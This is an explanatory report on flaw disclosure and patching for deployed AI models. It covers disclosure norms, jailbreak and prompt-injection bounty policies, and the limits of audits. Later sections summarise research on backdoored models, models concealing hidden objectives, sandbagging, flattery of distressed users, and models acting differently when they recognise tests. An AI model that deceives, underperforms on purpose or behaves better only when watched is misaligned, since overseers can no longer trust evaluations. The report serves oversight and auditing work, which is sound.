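# Vulnerability disclosure and patching duties for deployed machine learning models

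## How software flaws are reported and patched, and why trained models are different

Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a software security flaw first to the people who can fix it and later to everyone else, and patching means fixing it. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) traces the disclosure process back about thirty years. It now has standard roles, customary deadlines and a shared numbering system. Machine learning models, the trained systems behind chatbots, spam filters and coding assistants, have no established process. Their developers have mostly borrowed the one used for software, which suits some parts of an AI product well and others badly.

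### One bug, from private report to patch

React is a free software library that many websites use to build their pages. On 29 November 2025 a researcher, Lachlan Davidson, privately reported a flaw in the part of React that runs on web servers. An attacker could run their own code on such a server, without logging in, by sending it a specially built web request. According to the React Team's *Critical Security Vulnerability in React Server Components* (2025), security staff at Meta confirmed the report the next day. By 1 December the team had a fix and had begun working with hosting companies and other open-source projects to test it and put temporary blocks in place. On 3 December the team published the fix and a public advisory together, but held back the technical details until more people had installed the fix.

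This process is called coordinated disclosure. The people who can fix a flaw learn of it first, and the public learns of it later, on an agreed timetable. The four days of silence were the embargo. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* describes the purpose as reducing the attacker's advantage while the flaw is being repaired, and divides the work into discovery, reporting, validation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. Whoever runs the software is responsible for deployment, and the problems in the React case arose at that step.

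Attackers can use a published patch to find the flaw it fixes. The React patch ran to about 700 lines, most of them unrelated to the hole, and the security firm Miggo believes the team padded it on purpose to hide the important change (*Red Herrings and AI Slop Debunking React2Shell Misinformation*). If so, the padding gave defenders roughly 30 hours before someone published a working attack. *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), from Japan's incident response centre, JPCERT/CC, describes the attacks on one server. Attackers installed cryptocurrency-mining software on it two days after the advisory, and others added back doors over the following two days. More than 100 internet addresses sent it suspicious requests. The owner found out on 7 December, when a visitor reported that the site's front page had been replaced with a warning to install the patch.

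Researchers who tried to break the patches found two more flaws within days, one of which let an attacker freeze a server. The first fix for that flaw was incomplete, and the team had to issue another, according to the React Team's *Denial of Service and Source Code Exposure in React Server Components* (2025). The team said such follow-up discoveries are common after a critical flaw and generally a sign of a healthy response.

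### Bounties, coordinators, identifiers and scores

Davidson had an easy way to report to Meta because it runs a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report valid security flaws under published rules. A bounty gives a finder a reason to report a flaw instead of selling or ignoring it, and its rules let the company influence which flaws people look for.

Finders who cannot get an answer from the vendor, or who have found a flaw that affects many vendors, can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. CERT/CC checks the report and decides whether to take the case. It may decline a valid report because the flaw is minor or its staff are busy. If it takes the case, it contacts the vendor, helps develop and test a patch if necessary, and warns the makers of other products that contain the faulty part.

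CERT/CC cannot order a vendor to fix a flaw, but it controls when it publishes the flaw. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets publication at 45 days whether or not a patch exists, sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the fix requires changing something like a technical standard. CERT/CC argues for a deadline because finders who see no responsible route to publication often feel they must go public themselves to make the vendor act. It opposes a much shorter deadline because large organisations already find 45 days hard to meet.

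The React advisory carried two labels that are common in this field. One, CVE-2025-55182, is the flaw's identifier in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that the non-profit MITRE runs with US government backing. More than 530 organisations can issue these identifiers, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). An identifier lets a vendor, a hospital and a government agency know that they are discussing the same flaw, but it does not indicate how urgent the flaw is.

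The other label was a score of 10.0, the maximum on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) labels scores of 9.0 and above "critical". Part of the score reflects how hard the attack is, including whether it works over a network and whether it requires unusual conditions. The rest reflects the damage. The basic score measures only severity, and estimating risk also requires information about actual attacks and the particular organisation's systems (Rapid7, 2023).

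The system for reporting and patching flaws is already struggling with ordinary software. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that runs the database, reported that CVE submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its staff added severity scores and product lists to nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, a record, and still fell behind. Since April 2026 they have routinely added these details only to entries that meet certain priority criteria. One analyst in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) forecast about 70,000 new entries for 2026, up from 48,171 the year before. Some of the workload comes from AI tools that search for bugs. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, participants complained of duplicate reports, false alarms and invented flaws, and several speakers argued that the shortage is now in checking and repairing flaws.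 Any proposal to send AI flaws through the same channels has to account for these limits.

### What a deployed model consists of

The chatbot or AI agent that people call "the model" usually has several components, and different people may control each one.

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine its behaviour. A large language model has billions of them. A fairly short program combines them with the input text and calculates which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next.

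The system prompt is a layer above the weights. It contains standing instructions that the model receives before anything the user types, such as "you are a support assistant for this airline; do not discuss other companies". It is ordinary text, and the model reads it in the same stream as the user's text, which is itself a weakness. CIRCL's *CWE 1427*, a copy of an entry in MITRE's catalogue of weakness types, notes that a model often cannot tell malicious instructions from legitimate ones, including when the malicious ones are hidden in outside material that the product feeds to it.

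Many products add safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. The rest of the product includes the website or app, the documents the model can search, the tools it can operate, and the user accounts. The same weights can therefore behave differently depending on where they are used. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's model Claude, which people use in several versions and modes, through Anthropic's website, a programming interface, or other companies' products such as the coding tool Cursor.

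The developer trains the model, and a deployer uses it in its own product or work. One company can be both. An airline that builds a support assistant on another company's model is a deployer. It writes the system prompt and chooses the documents the assistant uses, but it normally cannot change the weights.

How the developer releases the weights matters just as much. The weights of a hosted model stay on servers that the developer or a cloud partner controls, and users send requests over the internet. The developer can therefore change the model for everyone at once, without the customer installation step that failed in the React case. However, Cattell and colleagues observe that users of hosted models usually cannot see which version they have, and that outsiders cannot reproduce the original problem once the developer has changed the model.

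Anyone can download, copy and alter the weights of an open-weight model. Outsiders can keep studying the flawed version indefinitely, but the developer can only offer a better version and hope that people switch. Some people with copies will never hear of the flaw, and a few may have chosen the old version because of it.

Many faults in deployed machine learning systems are ordinary software bugs. For example, a program that loads a file of weights may also run malicious code hidden in the file. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and software, argues that CVE identifiers should usually be assigned to the frameworks and applications around a model, not to the model itself. An AI working group that reports to the CVE Board likewise holds that most issues arise in the applications. The existing process for reporting and patching handles these bugs about as well as it handles bugs in React, but it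 works less well for faults in what the model has learned.

### Where trained models depart from the routine

The React flaw was in one place in the code, where the program looked up a value without checking that the sender had any right to it. An engineer could point to the line, change it and explain why the attack no longer worked. A model that gives out dangerous instructions when someone phrases the request as a poem has no such line, because the behaviour comes from very many weights acting together. Nobody can yet work out a model's full behaviour from its weights. Cattell and colleagues write that the remedy may be to retrain the model, change its architecture or redefine its purpose. A developer can then check that the original poem no longer works, but it is much harder to show that no other poem will.

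Most chatbots also choose each next word partly at random, so the same request can produce a harmful answer once and harmless ones afterwards. If a request produces a harmful answer once in 200 tries on average, someone who tries it 100 times has about a 60% chance of never seeing one, while a service that receives it a million times a day will produce about 5,000 a day. For this reason, Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, want reports about a model's outputs to state how often the bad output appears.

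Even a confirmed bad output may not be a flaw, because everyone expects models to make some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. A report that one junk message got through is nearly useless to the vendor, and even thousands of such messages may add little, but a report of an easy way to get any message through is valuable. Some other outputs are unacceptable to a developer even once. Where a failure falls between these extremes has to be judged case by case.

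That judgement would be easier if developers had written down exactly what their models should do. Letting strangers run code on a React server was clearly a flaw even without such a document. The intended behaviour of a general-purpose chatbot is only partly specified, and much of it concerns matters on which people disagree, such as fairness or when frank advice becomes harmful. Cattell and colleagues describe two ways this can go wrong. A critic can collect the ordinary errors of a sound system and present them as evidence of a serious flaw, and a vendor can dismiss a real problem by claiming, on figures no outsider can check, that the system is performing within normal limits.

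Software patches sometimes break things that used to work, which engineers call a regression, but a programmer can trace which other parts of the program depend on the changed lines. A model uses largely the same weights to answer questions about chemistry, tax and poetry, so further training that teaches it to refuse questions about nerve agents may also make it refuse a student's questions about pesticides. The developer will find this out only through testing or user reports.

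Finally, one flaw can affect several companies' models at once. Longpre and Appel call such flaws transferable: a weakness in one system is often present in similar ones, probably because companies train their models in similar ways on overlapping data. A software flaw can also affect several products. At least six other tools contained the faulty React code, but they all took it from the same source, so one team could write the fix for all of them. Competing AI companies share no such component, so each has to find its own remedy, and a company that publishes details of a flaw it has fixed may give attackers a method that still works on its rivals' models.

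### Who must look, tell, fix and pay

Many flaws in trained models fall outside the CVE system, the public catalogue of software flaws. OpenAI (2025), which can issue CVE identifiers for its own products, excludes jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards) and hallucinations from its CVE policy and asks people to report them through other channels. It also generally assigns no identifier to flaws on its own servers. This is partly reasonable, because an identifier mainly helps people who have to install a fix, but it means a flaw in a hosted model can appear and disappear without being catalogued. OpenAI is not unusual in treating jailbreaks separately. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025), a survey of 264 companies, found that 36% had no disclosure channel and that jailbreaks were in scope only 27% of the time.

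For many flaws in trained models, there is no settled custom yet for who should do what. Developers know their models best, but Longpre and colleagues argue that developers cannot find every critical flaw alone, particularly when people use a model in settings its developer never considered. Outsiders can find others, but they have no obligation to look and may fear a lawsuit if they do.

When a flaw affects several companies' models, the person who finds it usually has to tell each company at present, because companies that receive a report do not pass it on by default. Someone who finds a flaw in five companies' models has to file five reports on five different forms.

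To fix a flaw in a deployed model, the developer can retrain the model or put a filter in front of it, and the deployer can rewrite the system prompt or switch off a feature. Each may reasonably think the other is better placed to act. For a downloaded open-weight model, the only person able to fix the flaw may be someone unknown to the developer who does not want to.

The search, the retraining, and the harm done before a fix arrives all cost money. Deployers also lose money when their product stops working because the developer repaired something else.

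## Deciding what counts as a flaw

Anyone who receives a report about a model has to decide first whether it describes a flaw, and then what kind. The answer often determines which team reads the report, whether the finder can earn a reward and how long the details stay private. For ordinary software, the CVE catalogue defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. That definition covers the React vulnerability, but not a chatbot that tells a man having a breakdown that all his plans are brilliant.

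### Flaw, incident, hazard, vulnerability

Longpre and colleagues use "flaw" as the broadest term, for any set of conditions or behaviours that allows a violation of a written or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects of an AI system. An "incident" is an event that has already caused harm, loss or a policy violation. They define "hazard" and "vulnerability" identically, as conditions that may lead to an incident. The only difference they note is that safety engineers use "hazard" and security specialists use "vulnerability".

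That is not much help to someone sorting reports. Their reporting form separates the two by asking whether a person with bad intent could use the flaw. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) draws a similar line. It defines a hazard as any condition that can result in harm to people, property or the environment, and a threat as the security version, which can count as one type of hazard. Risk is separate because it also includes how likely and how severe the harm is. A model that scores job applicants unfairly is a hazard before any employer buys it, but the risk depends on how many employers buy it and how much they trust the scores.

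An incident need not involve a vulnerability. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024), in *To Err is AI*, point to two cases in which lawyers filed court papers citing precedents that a chatbot had invented. Nobody attacked anything, but the lawyers, their clients and the courts all suffered. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared a large collection of AI incidents with a standard list of security weaknesses in products built on language models. More than a third of the incidents (2,394) involved no vulnerability in a language model. They included facial recognition that misidentified people and hiring tools that discriminated. The exact share means little, since one of the source databases collects AI harms of every kind, but a team that accepts only vulnerabilities would have to turn away all of these cases.

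### Whose policy

Longpre and colleagues' definition depends on a policy, as does any definition that covers more than security. The same output can breach one product's policy and comply with another's. Cattell and colleagues compare two models from 2023. Meta released Llama 2 with an extensive model card, a document that describes a model's uses and limits. Mistral released a model with a sparse card, as a base for other companies to train further and build into their own systems. A finder could hold Meta to what its card said, but Mistral had promised very little.

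The developer writes most of the policy on what counts as a flaw, in its model cards, usage rules and bounty terms. A deployer adds its own rules, so a remark about a rival airline may be a flaw in one airline's assistant and acceptable everywhere else. Legislators add further rules, and outside evaluators apply their own standards when they decide what to publish. Longpre and colleagues concede that defining a reportable flaw involves value judgements that others may dispute.

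People also have unusually high expectations of AI products. Many people expect a chatbot to refuse to write an abusive letter, but as Piao, Li and Woods (2025) observe in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, nobody expects a spell-checker to refuse to correct one.

### Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, step by step

Cattell and colleagues define a flaw more narrowly than Longpre and colleagues do, as unexpected behaviour outside the defined intent and scope of the model's design. Their proposed process, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, therefore begins with the vendor publishing a card that documents the whole system, including any filters around the model. Under "intent", the vendor states what the system is for and, as far as possible, how well it works. One of their examples is a malware detector that wrongly flags one harmless file in 1,000 and misses one malicious file in ten.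 Under "scope", the vendor lists known problems that it cannot or will not fix within the next year.

A finder then submits the inputs, the outputs that the model should not have produced, and an argument that these outputs breach the card. The vendor checks that the samples support the finder's claim, then decides whether the behaviour is within scope and violates the stated intent. It can reject the report on either ground, ask for more data, or object that the samples are unrepresentative. In the malware example, if the detector missed 50 of 100 malicious files picked at random, the vendor's figure is almost certainly wrong, but 50 misses prove nothing about that figure if the finder went looking for them.

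A finder whose report the vendor rejects can appeal to an independent panel. The panel can ask for the vendor's data and examine it without showing it to the finder. Cattell and colleagues expect vendors and finders to settle most cases without the panel.

Cattell and colleagues also propose a "common use" clause for general-purpose models that people use in ways the model card never mentions. Once a use passes a threshold of users or deployments, the vendor must accept reports about it. They don't specify the threshold. The adjudication panel can also recommend publishing a problem that remains out of scope. They suggest that the panels of outside experts in existing audit proposals could also serve as adjudicators.

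Organisers tested the process in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference. Over two days, 495 participants filed 200 reports against OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The organisers had deliberately given OLMo a card with claims no model could meet. According to McGregor and colleagues, the judges sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because they showed one example of a known kind of failure and no evidence of a systematic one. The judges then introduced $50 prizes for interesting single prompts, alongside $500 for systematic failures. They received so many single jailbreaks that they stopped paying for them at the end of the first day. One security engineer, frustrated by both decisions, then demonstrated systematic failures and earned $2,350.

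Outsiders can apparently learn to produce this sort of evidence, at least when judges coach them in person. The trial is weaker evidence for the independent panel, because the judges came from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes. It also showed why the card has to describe the whole system. The organisers had connected OLMo to its safety filter in a more permissive way than they realised. When the filter detected a harmful request, the set-up prompted OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, whereas a stricter one would have blocked the answer. Many of the reports reflected that choice, which the participants could not see.

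### Transluce's two categories

Transluce, a non-profit AI evaluator, has to decide whether to warn a developer before publishing a finding. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in August 2026, therefore sorts findings by whether a warning would help.

It treats a reproducible problem as a security vulnerability if it meets three conditions:

- The problem is clearly defined, and people widely agree that it is undesirable.
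- Malicious actors could exploit it to cause concrete harm in the near term, and it would give them meaningful help.
- A specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

Traditional security holes generally count as flaws, and so do a small minority of weaknesses in a model's safeguards, including universal jailbreaks and those that expose dangerous biological or hacking capabilities. Transluce generally reports these to the developer first.

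It classes most other problems with model behaviour as behavioural flaws, including flattery, deception, manipulation, hate speech and poor handling of mental health. It decides case by case whether to give advance notice of these flaws, considering whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make that fix in time, and whether secrecy would protect the public or merely keep people from choosing a safer product.

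The third condition makes sense as a rule about timing, because an embargo achieves little when nobody knows how to fix the problem. It would be odd as a general definition of a security vulnerability, because a dangerous weakness would not count simply because it was hard to fix. Transluce partly addresses this with an exception for details that would mainly help attackers, which it can withhold, especially when nobody can patch the system, as with open-weight models.

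### What developers' programmes accept

Developers decide for themselves what counts as a flaw when they choose which reports their disclosure programmes will accept. Piao and colleagues found that only 48 of the 264 AI companies they surveyed mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The 27% acceptance rate for jailbreaks in the previous section is based on only eleven policies that mentioned them, three of which accepted such reports. Ten policies accepted reports of harmful or insecure output and twelve excluded them. All nine that mentioned improper access to data accepted reports of it.

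The larger developers handle jailbreaks as follows. The entries for Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) come from *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). The entries for OpenAI and Google also draw on OpenAI (2026) and SecurityWeek.

| Developer | Treatment of jailbreaks |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Outside its public security and safety bounties; private campaigns cover particular dangers, such as biological weapons |
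| Anthropic | A bounty for accepted applicants covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; an open, unpaid programme covers cyberattack jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 |
| Google | Outside its AI bounty; users can report content through the product |
| Meta | Outside its disclosure programme |
| SpaceXAI | Outside its bounty; the company gives an email address for "model issues" |

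Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, is a less clear case. SecurityWeek reported that Google's AI bounty excluded it when the programme opened in October 2025. Longpre and colleagues looked at Google's form in January 2026 and found that three of its four categories of prompt attack were in scope, while content violations were directed elsewhere. Cattell and colleagues describe a similar rule at Microsoft, which excluded prompt injections unless they reached privileged information belonging to other users. Both companies seem to care more about what an attack achieves than about how it works.

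Piao and colleagues counted eight companies that explained their exclusions by citing a lack of demonstrable impact, and seven that regarded the behaviour as expected. Google stated in its policy that a jailbreak affected only the user's own session and that a complete remedy might be infeasible. The first point is reasonable when a user gets a chatbot to swear, but it is a poor argument when the answer helps the user make a weapon, since the victims are then outside the session. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute the second point, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples.

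An older copy of OpenAI's bounty rules on Bugcrowd excluded model safety issues because they were not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". The safety bounty that OpenAI opened in March 2026 accepts some of them, such as text that hijacks another person's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. OpenAI may also reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a discrete remedy. Jailbreaks remain excluded, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to get answers to five biological safety questions. OpenAI's general bug bounty now pays up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

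A developer may exclude a problem from its bug bounty and still consider it harmful, and several companies accept reports of such problems through other channels. These channels vary in quality. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI's safety address a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

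### Three cases

Suppose a chatbot shows one customer the contents of another customer's account. This counts as a flaw under every scheme. Longpre and colleagues would call it an incident, because private data has already reached the wrong person, and would call the weakness behind it a vulnerability if someone could exploit it deliberately. It would normally meet Transluce's three conditions. Developers' programmes also accept this kind of report most consistently, whether the cause is a faulty database query or a hidden instruction to the model. Whoever receives the report must still check that the data is real, since a model can invent a convincing name and address.

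The schemes differ on whether a universal jailbreak counts as a flaw. Longpre and colleagues would class it as a vulnerability, and Transluce names it as one. Under Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, the answer depends on the model card. If the card says that the product blocks harmful requests, a universal jailbreak is about as clear a violation as a finder could produce, because it works systematically. If the card describes a raw model with no protections, the same prompts only confirm what the vendor has already disclosed. At OpenAI, the answer depends on timing and subject. A jailbreak that the public bounty excludes could have won $25,000 in the biological campaign.

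The third case is a model that flatters distressed users and agrees with their delusions. There is no attacker, so it falls outside the CVE definition. Longpre and colleagues class it as a hazard, which becomes an incident once someone is harmed. Transluce would treat it as a behavioural flaw, and might publish without warning the developer if it thought users would benefit from knowing.

To report flattery under Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, the finder would need a statement of intent to cite and enough conversations to show a pattern. A vendor whose model card describes a "warm and supportive" companion could argue that the model is working as intended. The common-use clause might help the finder if the card doesn't mention emotional support but many people use the model for it. OpenAI's case-by-case exception requires a discrete remedy, which flattery usually lacks unless an update introduced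 it and the developer can withdraw that update, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in 2025.

### Can developers define their flaws away?

If a flaw is a breach of the developer's own document, the developer can remove the flaw by editing the document. Something similar happened at DEF CON with OLMo, whose model card claimed that it supported all common uses. One participant, a policy researcher, took that to include legal advice and showed that OLMo gave such advice readily and sometimes made it up. The judges responded by changing the card to disclaim legal advice. McGregor and colleagues say that this makes responsible users substantially less likely to repeat the harm done in the two court cases. They don't measure this effect, and lawyers in a hurry probably don't read model cards.

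They answer the broader objection by arguing that nobody can show that a model violates an intent its developer never stated. If OLMo's model card had said nothing about the model's uses, the policy researcher would have had no claim to test, and the judges could have dismissed the bad advice as ordinary error. Customers can also read a disclaimer, so a company that advertises an assistant for everything cannot rule out law, medicine and emotional support without weakening its sales pitch.

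The reply goes too far for a flaw like the leaked account, which is as obviously a flaw as the React hole was, even without a model card. It is much more persuasive for flattery, bias and error rates, but those are also the subjects on which a developer has the most freedom to set itself a lenient standard.

McGregor and colleagues suggest that developers could list the uses they support and treat everything else as unsupported. Developers currently do roughly the reverse, promoting a model's generality and disclaiming particular uses after something goes wrong. McGregor and colleagues also advise a developer that cannot judge flaw reports in some field to prohibit use of the model in that field and tune it to refuse such requests. Whether the model refuses is a useful test of a disclaimer. If it still answers legal questions after its developer has disclaimed them, users are in as much danger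 as before, although the developer has a better excuse.

The common-use clause would limit a developer's ability to reject reports as out of scope, since it could not disown a use that its customers had plainly adopted. But someone has to set the threshold for common use and appoint a panel that does not work for the developer. Otherwise, a developer that rejects a report is interpreting a document that it wrote and can rewrite.

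## What testing and audits can and cannot establish

Reviewers of ordinary software can read its code, but reading a model's weights reveals almost nothing directly. To check whether a model does what its developer says it should, auditors therefore have to combine weaker kinds of evidence. They count failures over many inputs and search for inputs that cause failures. If the developer allows it, they also study the model's internal calculations and training records.

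### What each kind of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts auditors' access into the kinds below. Activations are the numbers a model computes while processing an input. Gradients show how the output would shift if an input or a weight changed slightly.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
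| Black-box | Sends inputs and reads outputs | Test sets, hand-written attacks, automated trial and error |
| Grey-box | Some internal information as well, such as the probability of each possible next word | Attacks guided by that information |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune | Attacks guided by gradients, study of internal mechanisms, further training to bring out dormant abilities |
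| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, the developer's own test results | Tracing a problem to its source, aiming tests at gaps |

An auditor who can only send queries has to try one phrasing after another. Access to gradients makes the search much faster because they show which small changes make a forbidden answer more likely. A little fine-tuning can show whether a model that refuses to discuss nerve agents lacks the knowledge or has only learned to refuse.

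Black-box auditors cannot test a model separately from the filters around it. Participants at DEF CON had this problem when they attacked OLMo without seeing how the organisers had connected its safety filter. Training data also matters, because a good score means very little if the model was trained on the test questions.

Developers worry that auditors with white-box access to a model will leak its weights. Casper and colleagues suggest "de facto white-box" access, which would let auditors run any analysis they like without being able to copy the weights.

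*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box testing should be the minimum for any audit because it shows how the system behaves, works on any model, and carries less risk than deeper access. This is compatible with most of what Casper and colleagues argue, since they want deeper access where more scrutiny is needed and want every audit to state what access the auditors had. But *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omitted the level and type of access. Readers of those reports cannot tell whether a finding of "no serious problems" came from brief prompting or a month of access to the model's weights.

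### What a clean run of tests shows

Suppose a tester draws n requests at random from those a model will receive in deployment, and none of the answers is harmful. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%. When p is small, solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

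If a model passes a thousand tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.3%. At that rate, a model used 100 million times a day could fail 300,000 times a day. The real number may be far lower, or zero, but the tests cannot establish that. To lower the bound to ten failures a day, the tester would need 30 million tests in a row without a failure.

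These figures assume that the graders notice every failure. If they catch only half, the bound doubles. The figures also assume that the tests are independent. A thousand small variations on 20 prompts may provide little more evidence than 20 independent tests, for which the bound is roughly 15%.

The test requests must also resemble real use. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta note in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) that most testing is still limited to English. Suppose a service handles 100 million requests a day, 1% of them are in languages that the tester left out, and the model fails on all of those. The service would produce a million failures a day even if the tester had run a billion tests in English without finding one.

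Random testing is a poor measure of security against attackers, because attackers choose their inputs. If one prompt in a trillion gets past a model's safeguards, random testing will almost certainly miss it, and the average failure rate will look excellent. But an attacker needs to find only one such prompt, and can then reuse it and post it online. The useful measure is how much effort a skilled person needs to find one, which testers can estimate only by having skilled people try. If an expert fails after 40 hours, this shows only that 40 hours was not enough for that expert with those tools.

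### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

More access would help with many of these problems, but only up to a theoretical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two main results about a dishonest trainer who supplies a model containing a backdoor, a hidden way to change the model's output by slightly altering the input.

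The first backdoor construction works for any model and covers testers with black-box access, who can only send queries. The trainer adds a hidden check for a digital signature, a code that proves who sent a message, and only someone with the secret key can produce an input that passes. These testers cannot feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the honest one differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as does most internet security.

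The second proof covers white-box access, but only for certain simple models, including one built on random Fourier features. The trainer follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. An auditor who has the weights and the training data still cannot feasibly tell the resulting model from an honestly trained one. The proof assumes that a particular mathematical problem, related to those behind some quantum-resistant encryption, is hard to solve.

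Both assumptions are standard but unproven. The results also concern deliberate sabotage by someone who understands cryptography. No secret key protects a chatbot's tendency to flatter people, and auditors can and do find such tendencies. The white-box proof does not cover the large language models in commercial use. If the assumptions hold, it does show that no general method of inspecting a finished model can reliably certify that it is free of backdoors. For the white-box construction, a buyer would do better to control the source of the trainer's random numbers, which means supervising the training.

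### Searching models with planted flaws

Experiments can measure how well auditors find flaws that are less perfectly hidden. In the best-known design, one team trains a model to have a secret fault and other teams try to find it. The first team knows what the fault is, so it can score the others.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers trained the model to exploit supposed errors in reward models, the automated systems often used to score answers when training chatbots, and to conceal this aim when asked. For example, it learned to add chocolate to recipes where it did not belong. Four teams then had three days to work out what was wrong. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model,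 failed.

This is consistent with the argument for deeper access, but four teams is a very small sample. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the comparison cannot show which mattered more. The data was also unusually helpful because the researchers had taught the model its aim partly through documents describing the supposed errors. A real developer's training data would rarely contain a written description of the flaw.

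Anthropic researchers later gave the same task to an AI agent, in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The agent found the hidden aim in 13% of single investigations, and pooling the results of many investigations raised this to 42%. An audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no flaw if the auditor would probably have missed it.

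*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) broadened the test to 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as secretly favouring a particular country. Asking the models directly did not reveal these behaviours. An AI agent investigated them with various sets of tools, and did best with black-box tools that used a second model to generate varied prompts. Tools for examining a model's internals sometimes helped, but several that worked well alone gave the agent little help. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. It was easier to detect in models that had learned it from documents than in those that had learned it from examples of the behaviour.

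These results complicate the case for white-box access. Access to the weights permits more kinds of search, but an auditor who cannot use them well may do better with many queries.

The UK's AI Security Institute ran a harder auditing game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), to test whether auditors could detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test. One team prepared five models, some of which hid their abilities under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably identify them. The sandbagging models imitated weaker ones well enough to defeat black-box methods. Training on a single correct demonstration brought out their hidden abilities, but training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

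In most experiments with planted flaws, the auditors knew or strongly suspected there was something to find. Auditors of a commercial model don't know that, and they have to decide when to stop looking. Planted flaws are still the best available way to test auditors, because they give a detection rate that readers can use to judge how far to trust a report that found no flaws.

### Models that recognise a test

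Every method that relies on a model's behaviour assumes that the model behaves the same way outside the test, which may not hold if the model can tell it is being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the one from a test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. Models have become much more capable since then, so they are probably no worse at this now.

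A model that recognises it is being tested may behave differently than it would in real use. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, and its rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. The trained model also remarked more often that it was probably in a test, and the researchers showed that this awareness lowered the rate. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use, and nobody can say exactly how much.

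If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, clean results show only how it behaves when tested, and more tests of the same kind don't help. Auditors can make tests more realistic, for instance by replaying real conversations, or use white-box access to suppress the internal signals that accompany recognition. Transluce lists evaluation awareness as a behavioural flaw, which seems right, since it undermines the evidence about all the other flaws.

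Developers can cause a similar problem. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the test questions can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Transluce may therefore withhold some of its attack prompts so that it can still check whether a developer has fixed the wider problem.

### Access levels and the AEF-1 standard

Audits differ so much in depth that several groups have proposed ways of labelling them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels. It describes the first as the peak of practice in January 2026 and recommends it as a baseline. The second, proposed as a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's word. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. According to the paper, the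 third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses four ratings, the lowest of which is "inadequate access". If any stage of a system's life gets that rating, so does the whole system. A developer that withholds its training records would then get the lowest rating instead of a report that leaves them out.

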